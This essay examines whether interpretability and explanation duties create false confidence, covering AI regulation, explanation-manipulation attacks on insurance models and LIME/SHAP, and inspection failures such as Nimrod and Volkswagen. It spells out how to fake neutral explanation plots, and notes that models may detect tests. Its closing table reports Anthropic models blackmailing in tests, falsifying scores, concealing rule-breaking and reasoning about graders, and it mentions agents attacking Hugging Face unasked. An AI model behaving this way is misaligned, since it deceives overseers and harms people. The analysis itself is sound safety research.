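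A more important change came in February 2026. Since 2023 Anthropic had promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training or hold back models beyond certain danger levels until it had particular protections in place. Version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), weakened that promise by replacing hard commitments with goals on which Anthropic would publicly grade itself. According to the company's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a single company might be unable to meet the higher requirements, since the research organisation RAND had found that nobody could yet protect a model's files against the most capable states. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

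Anthropic did not justify the change by saying that it could now see inside its models, though this would have been an obvious time to use interpretability as cover for going ahead. The change still matters because the old promise gave the company a reason to hurry its safety research. A forum essay with the same title as the announcement, by someone who helped develop these policies, describes them as intended "forcing functions": a company that has said a model is unsafe to train without some protection has to develop the protection or stop. Amodei had written in 2025 that internal check-ups would probably be a key part of testing and deploying the most capable models. Slow progress on those check-ups might have delayed a release under a firm promise, but under the new system it might lead to nothing worse than a poor grade.

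That September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, notes that interpretability is one of four areas he thought would benefit from the time.

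Here the lack of understanding counted as a reason to go slower, which fits the warning better than the licence. But although Amodei had predicted in 2025 that interpretability would provide the decisive evidence, what changed his mind was what the agents did, as one would expect from Greenblatt's argument.

In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, which says the main purposes were to improve the security of the model's files and "the quality of its alignment". Amodei did not mention interpretability there, although he wrote elsewhere in the essay that the risk of losing control depends partly on how well developers can look inside a model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining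 to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Earlier in November, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

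In none of these decisions did Anthropic cite a reassuring interpretability result as grounds for going faster, so there is no documented case of the moral hazard that critics fear. There is still a looser kind of reliance, on understanding that researchers don't yet have. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he believes developers can build AI safely and the right choices can make the risks "very small". He thinks those risks depend partly on looking inside models. Lifland doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and thinks making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown.

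A proposal from OpenAI would tie the pace of development to understanding. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that companies use a model's error in predicting text as a shared measure of progress. As Kaplan (2026) describes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would adopt limits based partly on this measure, and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. Demanding milestones would slow companies down, but if the milestones were vague, a striking but partial result could be enough to let a company start on its next model. A company that overrated its tools would then repeat the mistake of the one that doubled its deployments. Because each company would make the commitment individually, the plan's effect depends heavily on who judges whether a company has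 met its milestone. Amodei's plan for outside evaluators with employee-like access could help, provided the milestone is measurable.

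## Laws and policies that require explanations

OpenAI's proposed milestones would be voluntary promises about understanding the most capable models. Existing laws that require explanations mostly cover more ordinary matters, such as why a bank refused someone a loan. These laws can still create false confidence, because an explanation that satisfies them can look like proof that the system behind it is sound.

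### The EU AI Act

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it.

Article 13 covers what the provider tells the deployer. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state how accurate the system is and what is known to affect its accuracy. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Article 13 doesn't specifically require the provider to measure how often an explanation matches what the system computed.

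A provider could probably comply without examining the model's internals, for example by explaining clearly what a score of 70 means and for whom it is unreliable. But explanation tools are an obvious way to show compliance. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists "explainability techniques" as contributing to the transparency that Article 13 requires. Faithful explanations do contribute to it, but compliance documents may not show whether an explanation is faithful.

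Article 14 requires human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The system's design and instructions must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause this bias. A clerk who has to process a hundred applications in a morning may know about automation bias and still accept every score. Awareness is also hard to enforce because an inspector can check whether a manual contains a warning, but not whether anyone kept it in mind.

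Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The European Commission's *Article 86* page lists exceptions, and the right applies only where no other EU law provides it. An article from AlgoSoc argues that the right may have limited practical effect beside a similar one in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

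A bank might comply by telling an applicant that software estimated her risk of default, that a loan officer relied on the estimate, and that the main elements were two missed payments and a short job history. She would then know what to dispute, but not whether the model is fair, because an explanation of her case could be accurate while the model treats other applicants badly.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

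The postponement doesn't cover Article 86, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page still gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the postponement does cover the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation before December 2027. It is too early to know whether the Act's duties will make deployers more careful or just make them feel more comfortable.

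### The EU code for general-purpose models

Language models such as Claude and those behind ChatGPT fall under separate rules for general-purpose AI. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show compliance, though the Future of Life Institute notes that this isn't conclusive evidence. The code's drafters expected its safety chapter to be relevant to only 5 to 15 companies.

The code doesn't make interpretability a condition of release. In the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies recognise that finding the best methods for understanding advanced models and making them safe "remains an evolving challenge". They also recognise that they will often need to use at least the state of the art, so the code could require more as the tools improve. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists "transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" among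 the possible safety measures. This means being able to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which isn't interpretability in the strict sense.

The code's most useful provision for interpretability is about access to models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies must give qualified outside evaluators adequate access to a model, which can include its activations and gradients. Companies can skip outside evaluation if they have already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. With access to activations, evaluators can choose their own methods and look for faults the company hasn't mentioned, which they couldn't do with only the company's written explanation.

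### American rules and proposals

The United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before modern AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not exempt lenders from this requirement.

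Under the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders' explanations can be brief. It says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so they can just list "length of residence." For systems that add up points, the commentary gives two ways to find the main reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or among all applicants.

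These methods can give different reasons for the same denial. Suppose a rejected applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. The averages among people who only just passed are 35 and 40, so she is further behind on income. The averages among all applicants are 38 and 55, so compared with them she is further behind on credit history. Either reason would comply, and neither would be false. An explanation can therefore be selective without being deceptive, because the lender has to choose a comparison.

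Recent state laws on the most capable models include California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and has a similar requirement. Neither requires developers to explain how their models work internally. A template from the evaluation organisation METR (2025) draws on both the EU code and SB 53. Frameworks of this kind mostly describe how a company will assess and reduce risks.

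SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes it unusually relevant to safety-washing. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it would not cover much of the sincere exaggeration that critics worry about. It also would not help a reader who misunderstood an honest report.

Some proposals call for the federal government to pay for interpretability and reward it. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) recommends long-term funding, dedicated computing power and a working group on standards at NIST, the US standards agency. The submission also describes a system that runs researchers' code in the same secure facility as a model. Researchers can study the model's calculations without being able to copy its parameters, which removes one of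 a company's reasons for refusing access.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* goes further, proposing that federal agencies prefer interpretable AI when they buy systems for high-stakes work. Agencies could count poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. This would give developers a commercial reason to study their models, but it depends on a ranking of systems by interpretability, which doesn't exist. The memo acknowledges that such a ranking is hard to define and that standard measures may be premature. Until those measures exist, an agency might reward the company with the most impressive presentation. The memo itself calls interpretability "the AI equivalent of an MRI", a comparison that Amodei mostly used for a future goal.

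### How to make an insurance model look neutral

American insurance regulators already receive explanations of machine-learning models. In its guidelines, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners expects insurers that use certain complex models to supply plots of how each input affects the prediction, with a sensible reason for each pattern. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) showed how an insurer could supply a reassuring plot while leaving its predictions for real customers almost unchanged.

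The trick exploits the way a *partial dependence plot* works. To find the plot's height at age 20, the insurer changes every customer's age to 20, leaves the rest of each record alone, and averages the model's predictions:

PD(20) = average of *f*(20, the rest of customer *i*'s record), over all customers *i*.

Some of these records describe a 20-year-old who has held a driving licence for 40 years. Nobody like that will ever buy a policy, so the insurer can change the model's predictions for such people without affecting a real customer. Xin and colleagues did this in four steps:

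1. They generated fake customers by choosing each detail independently, so that age no longer matched driving experience.
2. They trained a classifier to tell fake customers from real ones.
3. When the classifier judged a record to be real, they kept the original model's prediction.
4. When it judged a record to be fake, they returned a number chosen to move the plot to the height they wanted.

The number in the last step comes from simple algebra. Let *T* be the desired height of the plot at some age, λ the share of records at that age that the classifier calls fake, and ρ the original model's average prediction for the others. The fake records must then receive

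γ = [*T* − (1 − λ)ρ] / λ.

Suppose the original model predicts 0.20 claims a year for realistic 20-year-olds, the average for all customers is 0.12, and the classifier labels 80% of the altered records fake. The insurer sets γ to (0.12 − 0.2 × 0.20) / 0.8, which is 0.10. The plot at age 20 now shows 0.12, the same as for everyone else, but the insurer still predicts 0.20 for an actual 20-year-old.

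Xin and colleagues tried the method on nearly 100,000 French car insurance records. The model predicted how often customers would claim, which is one factor in setting a premium. The modified model's plots for the driver's age and the car's value were nearly flat. The method also hid the effects of age and race in a model that predicted reoffending from COMPAS, a much-studied set of American criminal justice records.

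The method worked even on simulated data with only weak correlations between inputs (0.3), where the modified model kept about 92% of the original predictions. In the same simulation, the researchers also made an input with no real influence appear to have a strong one. An insurer might use this to appear to comply with a rule about how much weight each factor should carry, such as California's requirement that three mandatory factors count for more than the optional ones in car insurance.

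Nobody has shown that an insurer has done any of this, and age can be a lawful basis for a premium. The method also assumes that the regulator can't inspect the insurer's code, where the classifier might be easy to spot. A regulator without the code could ask for a separate line for each customer instead of one average line. On the COMPAS data, these lines revealed the manipulation, but only when the researchers plotted all of them. Lines for the 10th and 90th percentiles hid much of it.

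Huang and Hooker, in an article for business leaders, call the result "interpretability arbitrage" and recommend checking what the model predicts for real groups of customers, such as each age band. This would expose the trick, because real customers still get the original predictions. But it wouldn't fully replace the plot, because young drivers also tend to be inexperienced, and a gap between age bands doesn't show whether the model is responding to age or inexperience. The plot is meant to separate the two by using predictions for people who don't exist, which also makes it easy to manipulate.

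### LIME, SHAP and fairwashing

The insurance method builds on *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019). LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the predictions for many slightly altered copies of a person's record. SHAP also tests the model on altered records. Slack and colleagues built a model that judged real people by a sensitive characteristic such as race, but switched to an irrelevant input when it detected an altered record, so the explanations could point to the irrelevant input instead. The attack worked better on LIME than on SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt at a defence.

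A company can also mislead people without changing the model. In 2019, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues coined the term "fairwashing" for promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. They searched for short lists of rules that closely imitated an unfair model but looked fairer than the model.

Suppose a lender's model unfairly rejects some women, and many different lists of simple rules agree with 90% of its decisions. The lender publishes a list that mentions only income and debt. If most of the disagreements are women whom the model rejected but the published rules would have accepted, the list doesn't explain the unfair rejections, even though the lender could truthfully label it "90% accurate".

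These attacks don't transfer directly to interpretability tools for language models, because those tools read activations. But developers face the same conflict of interest, because they may be able to choose among several plausible accounts of their models. A language model that recognises a test could also behave better during it, much as the insurance model responds differently to impossible customers than to real ones. The insurer had to build that difference in on purpose, but a language model might acquire it in training without anyone intending it.

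### Whether these duties legitimise poor systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that tell people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They miss an algorithm's mistakes, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse. The policies can still make a flawed algorithm acceptable, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the human in charge. Blame for a bad decision may then fall on a front-line worker rather than on the officials who bought the system.

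A rule that requires explanations assumes that recipients can use them to catch errors, but in the census experiments, practitioners given ready-made charts found few errors. If an agency can say that every decision comes with an explanation, objectors may find it harder to argue that the agency shouldn't use the system at all.

The EU Act partly addresses this. Article 14 presents human oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and data. Under the Act, then, oversight doesn't excuse a poor system. Green worries that it will in practice, because a named supervisor is cheaper to provide than an accurate model.

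Green's evidence is strongest on whether oversight works. It is harder to show that a particular agency would have abandoned a system if it hadn't been able to cite human oversight. He proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve these arguments before the system goes into use. He didn't conclude that governments should remove people from decisions.

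### What explanations are good for

The main defence of explanation rights is that people can't challenge a decision they know nothing about. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, makes this case in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) and wants explanations to be good enough for consumers to contest decisions effectively. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

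Even a very partial explanation can alert an applicant to an error, because she may know something the bank doesn't. If the bank cites two missed payments that belong to someone else with the same name, she can spot the mistake without understanding the model.

Regulators can use explanations in the same way. If a plot shows premiums jumping at age 38, an examiner has reason to ask about the data, but a smooth plot is no reason to stop asking questions. Without a duty to explain, a company with a bad model could keep quiet. The criticism therefore applies much more strongly to using explanations to certify models than to requiring explanations.

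### Rules that would be harder to satisfy with a misleading explanation

A rule can require companies to report results for real people alongside the explanation. For example, an insurer would have to report its predictions and errors for real customers in each age group, and explain any large gaps. It could still dispute the cause of a gap, but it couldn't hide the gap by changing its predictions for imaginary customers.

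A regulator can also require a model that people can read directly, if such a model is accurate enough. Xin and colleagues advise using a complex model with added explanations only when accuracy is critical and the need for interpretation is relatively low. A generalized additive model sometimes predicts about as well as a complex model, and it has no separate explanation to manipulate. This requirement could work for many loans and insurance policies, but not for chatbots.

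A language model company could easily satisfy a law that only required "an interpretability assessment" by presenting a few striking features and a diagram. The disclosure rule that Amodei prefers would let outsiders compare practices, but it wouldn't show them how well the methods work. An extension of Green's proposal could let a company count an interpretability check as a safeguard only if the company had tested it on models with known faults and reported how many faults the check missed. Results on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones, but they would give a regulator better evidence than a diagram would.

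Regulators also need a way to check what companies tell them. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council gave the EU's AI Office new powers over some AI systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can order a company to explain a system and provide access to it, and can appoint independent experts to help. It can also fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. A company that submitted a correctly calculated plot could still be fined if it had altered the model to make the plot look neutral.

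## Partial inspection in aviation, security, factories and car testing

The AI Office's new powers are too recent to show whether outside checks will keep AI companies honest. Regulators and buyers in other fields have relied for decades on inspections that examine only part of what matters, and some failed badly enough to leave a detailed record. A poor inspection leaves people worse off than no inspection only if it displaces something better, such as another check, a repair or ordinary caution.

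### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his report on the official inquiry he led, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave traced the danger to design changes that began in about 1969.

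The Nimrod fleet already had a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and a team at the Ministry of Defence finished it in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

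BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and deliberately didn't tell its customer how many. The hazard that destroyed the aircraft was both open and unclassified, and the ministry's team later rated it "tolerable". QinetiQ approved BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several errors in the safety case that would have been obvious to anyone who flew or repaired Nimrod. The safety case listed fire detection and suppression equipment in the zone where the fire started, but that zone had none. It described the duct as in use only when the engines were starting, although crews routinely used it throughout flight. It also put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although by 2006 the operational aircraft were having about one leak a fortnight.

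Officials took the finished safety case as evidence that someone had found and controlled the Nimrod's risks, and the fleet kept flying. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss, but that compares a bad safety case with a good one. With no safety case at all, the RAF would probably have kept flying the Nimrod anyway, because it already believed the aircraft was safe. The harm from having a bad safety case rather than none is less direct. The Military Aviation Authority says the false claim about fire suppression could discourage people from thinking further about fire, and Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the exercise diverted resources from managing safety.

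Haddon-Cave, who conducted the Nimrod inquiry, said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. He warned of "a false comfort in complexity" and endorsed an engineer's complaint that elaborate coloured diagrams dazzle both their makers and their viewers. He still called safety cases invaluable when used properly, but wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that their writers would look for ways the aircraft could fail. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes a method with the same aim, partly to counter confirmation bias.

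One failure can't settle whether safety cases work. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* criticizes an opponent of safety cases for giving the Nimrod failure too much weight. The safety researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little empirical evidence about the benefits of safety cases.

### Airport checkpoints

In 2015 undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, according to officials who knew the results and were cited in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). The government has never confirmed this figure, because the results are classified. The inspector general whose office ran the tests called the results "disappointing and troubling" in his testimony to Congress, *TSA* (Roth, 2015), and said they were consistent at all eight airports.

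If the figure is right, the checkpoints had a sensitivity of about 4%, though with only 70 tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 12%. Passing through such a checkpoint is almost no evidence that a passenger isn't carrying a bomb. Flights are still safe because hardly anyone tries to bring one aboard.

Two years earlier, the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had played down such tests by describing the testers as "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. Roth said the 2015 testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training.

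Meanwhile the TSA had been relaxing its checks by greatly expanding PreCheck, a faster screening scheme, from 2012. Roth approved of this for travellers the government had vetted, but the TSA also admitted some passengers at random, and broad categories of people on assumptions he considered questionable. The extra layers of security that should have compensated were often missing. One person who got faster screening had been in prison for violent felonies committed while in a domestic terrorist group.

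This looks like moral hazard, though Roth didn't say that the TSA relaxed its checks because it overrated its checkpoints. The agency probably didn't overrate them, since its own tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. If anyone had false confidence, it was more likely the public.

The checkpoints were still better than nothing, since an attacker can't be sure of getting through, and Roth saw no easy substitute for them. The covert tests were useful too, because within 24 hours of hearing the preliminary results, the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered a plan to correct the failures. But progress was slow. In *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) asked a source whether screeners had failed 80% of a later round, and the source replied, "You are in the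 ballpark."

A test of an inspection can be too easy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared covert tests run by local airport staff with the same tests run by staff from TSA headquarters. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that checkpoint screeners did better on the local tests in all three six-month periods it examined. At one airport, a screener said that officials hid every mock weapon in the same bag. At another, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. The TSA had been reporting the local results to the White House budget office as a measure of its performance.

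GAO also found that TSA inspectors had submitted nine security weaknesses to a formal process for fixing them, which had resolved none by September 2018. In 2025 the government began letting passengers keep their shoes on, and the inspector general's undercover tests then raised concerns about whether scanners could detect threats in footwear. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that the department had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership, and that the TSA had not formally responded after almost five months. According to International Business Times UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*, the department and the TSA say that they have taken all the recommended steps, and cite more than 1,000 undercover tests of their own, but the number of tests doesn't show how well the scanners performed.

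### The factory in Karachi

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. *Factory cleared for safety before deaths* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reports that many died behind locked exits. Three weeks earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. *Q & A* (2012) by Social Accountability International, the organisation behind the standard, dates the certificate to 20 August.

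Two inspectors had visited the factory. RINA defended the audit, saying that the factory met the standard at the time, about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed since. A worker told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on the days when auditors came. Neither account gives a buyer any reason to rely on such a certificate, since the inspectors either saw a factory prepared for their visit or certified conditions that soon changed.

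The German retailer KiK, the factory's main customer, relied on inspections. In a statement published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK said that a third party had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left", and that it had then placed its orders in good faith. After the fire, the owners' lawyer used the SA8000 certificate in their defence, according to a New York Times report archived by News Sniffer.

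Campaigners argue that this was worse than no inspection. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Fight for justice continues eight years on from garment factory fire* quotes their view that neither the owners nor KiK had any incentive to improve a factory that RINA had certified as safe. But the certificate was only three weeks old, too recent to have changed much, so the argument applies better to KiK's earlier audits. Those audits presumably found some problems, which the factory at least appeared to fix. They made little difference if KiK would have bought the clothes anyway, but they may have led to deaths if it would otherwise have sent its own engineers or chosen another factory. Nobody can know what KiK would have done, but this is the only one of the four cases in which a company has said publicly that it went ahead because inspectors had found nothing wrong.

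RINA had little to lose by being wrong. Survivors and labour groups complained to an Italian government body that mediates disputes about multinational companies. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, RINA refused to sign the resulting agreement, which would have led to payments for the families and required the company to improve its audits.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

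American regulators require cars to meet limits on pollution in a standard laboratory test. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test and turned on the full emissions controls only during it. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure to recognise the test, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Nearly half a million cars in the United States had the software.

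The laboratory measured the exhaust accurately, but regulators and customers mistakenly treated the result as evidence of what the cars would do on the road. Regulators therefore allowed Volkswagen to sell the cars, and customers believed they met the standard. For these cars, the test did very little to reduce pollution in normal use, and it gave everyone a reason not to look further. It made Volkswagen's deception more convincing, but it was probably still better than no test for the industry as a whole, because without it honest manufacturers would have had less reason to fit good controls.

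The EPA responded by making its tests less predictable. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the agency told manufacturers it was adding evaluations to look for such software.

### Acceptance sampling

Factories and their customers have a way of inspecting a tiny part of a delivery and knowing what the result is worth. Suppose a buyer receives 10,000 bolts, tests 52 chosen at random, and accepts the delivery if no more than three of them are defective. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* uses this rule as its example. If a share *p* of the bolts is defective, the probability that the buyer accepts the delivery is very nearly

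*P*(accept) = Σ C(52, *d*) *p*ᵈ (1 − *p*)⁵²⁻ᵈ, for *d* = 0, 1, 2 and 3,

where C(52, *d*) is the number of ways to choose *d* bolts from 52.

| Defective bolts in the delivery | Chance that the buyer accepts it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 98% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 15% | 4% |

The buyer tests about 0.5% of the bolts but knows in advance how often the rule will accept a bad delivery. A buyer who can't tolerate a 22% chance of accepting a delivery with 10% defects can test more bolts or allow fewer failures. American rules for inspecting food containers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, include a curve for every sampling plan that shows how often it accepts deliveries at each defect rate, so anyone can look up the error rate.

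The figures assume that the 52 bolts are picked at random, so they are meaningless if the supplier chooses them. The method is also unsuitable for defects that are rare but disastrous. A single bolt that would bring down a bridge has about a 0.5% chance of being among the 52, and even if the tester found it, the rule would still accept the delivery.

### What makes a partial inspection helpful

Acceptance sampling differs from the failures in four ways: the people relying on the inspection know how often it misses a defect, the inspector is independent, the party under inspection can't adapt to the test, and someone has to act on what the inspector finds.

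| Case | Known error rate | Independent inspector | No adapting to the test | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | No | In name only | Yes | Not enforced |
| US checkpoints | Inside government only | Not applicable: the TSA screens passengers itself | No | Weak |
| Karachi factory | No | Doubtful | No, by a worker's account | Partly |
| Volkswagen | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acceptance sampling | Yes | Yes, if the buyer tests | Yes, if the choice is random | Yes |

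No single condition is enough to make partial inspection effective. Volkswagen fooled the EPA for years, even though the agency was independent and could keep a car off the market. An aircraft can't change its behavior during an inspection, but engineers still left the hazards unresolved. TSA officials knew roughly how often their screeners failed, yet the failures continued.

Of these conditions, a known error rate matters most for preventing false confidence. It tells people how cautious to remain, even though it doesn't improve the inspection. An airport that admits to catching 4% of mock weapons would have trouble justifying a decision to relax its other checks. The remaining conditions keep the error rate accurate, because it stops being accurate if the inspector has a reason to flatter the results or the inspected party learns what to expect.

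### How far the comparison applies to AI

Developers don't know the error rates of their interpretability tools on natural defects. They can test the tools in auditing games, where researchers plant a defect in a model for auditors to find, much as the TSA tests screeners with a mock bomb in a suitcase. Screeners in the TSA's local tests recognised the bag, and interpretability tools may likewise pick up traces of how researchers planted the defect.

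Acceptance sampling can help with common faults after release, once there are customer conversations to sample. Suppose a company draws 3,000 of these conversations at random and finds no serious fault in any of them. It can be 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 contains a serious fault its inspectors would recognise. At a million conversations a day, that still allows for almost 1,000 faulty conversations daily. The sample also gives no information about faults that no customer has triggered yet, such as one that depends on a hidden trigger.

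Developers currently do most of the work of examining the internals of their own leading models, much as local airport staff tested their own colleagues. Outside evaluators would help, provided they could publish their results.

The duty to act is even weaker, because neither SB 53 nor the EU's code makes a model's release depend on interpretability findings. Developers sometimes act on these findings anyway, but a company that finds something ambiguous the week before a launch is free to mark it "tolerable".

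Volkswagen is the closest parallel for adapting to a test, because language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. The case also supports interpretability. The EPA measured only the exhaust, and an examiner who had read the car's software might have found the part that detected the test. Interpretability researchers hope to find such parts in a model, though its learned behaviour isn't written as lines of code they can read.

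AI audits differ from these inspections in other ways too. A diligent engineer could have caught the error about leaks in the Nimrod's safety case because the maintenance records contradicted it, but a new AI model has no service history. AI auditors also often don't know what form a dangerous mechanism would take, whereas factory inspectors know what a locked fire exit looks like. AI developers do have one advantage over all these inspectors. Ali Enterprises needed only to know the date of an audit to prepare for it, but developers can give a different test to each of a thousand identical copies of a model, and no copy retains anything from the others' tests.

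## Whether findings have raised or lowered concern about deployed models

If interpretability mainly served to make AI models look safe, its findings about real models should be mostly good news. Anthropic published enough findings in 2026 to check whether they are. The eleven below come from the paper on natural language autoencoders by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Anthropic's July post on the Jacobian lens, and two Anthropic system cards, which report a model's test results at release. One is the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners in April. The other is the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a June model that Anthropic also released to the general public, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.

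| Model | What interpretability found | Effect on concern | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | It sometimes threatened blackmail in a test once researchers switched off its signs of suspecting a test | Raised | Published the result after release |
| Opus 4.6 | A likely cause for replies in the wrong language | Raised | Found faulty training data |
| Opus 4.6 | No sign of a plan to deceive when it misreported a tool's result | Lowered | Checked the explanation with another tool |
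| Opus 4.6 | Signs of manipulation while it falsified a score | Raised | Published the example |
| Opus 4.6 | Unstated suspicion of being tested | Raised | Planned to check for it in later audits |
| Mythos Preview | Signs of concealment while early versions broke rules | Raised | Changed the training because of the behaviour |
| Mythos Preview | Unstated suspicion in about 29% of test conversations | Both | Judged the rate low enough |
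| Mythos Preview | Modest changes in behaviour when researchers weakened that suspicion | Lowered | Cited the result in a risk assessment |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that it knew it was breaking rules or inventing content | Raised | Fixed some training problems that its monitoring exposed |
| Mythos 5 | Unstated reasoning about how a grader would score its work | Raised | Made no training changes in direct response |
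| Mythos 5 | No dramatic changes when researchers weakened its suspicion of tests | Lowered | Took this as a sign that the tests weren't hiding severe misbehaviour |

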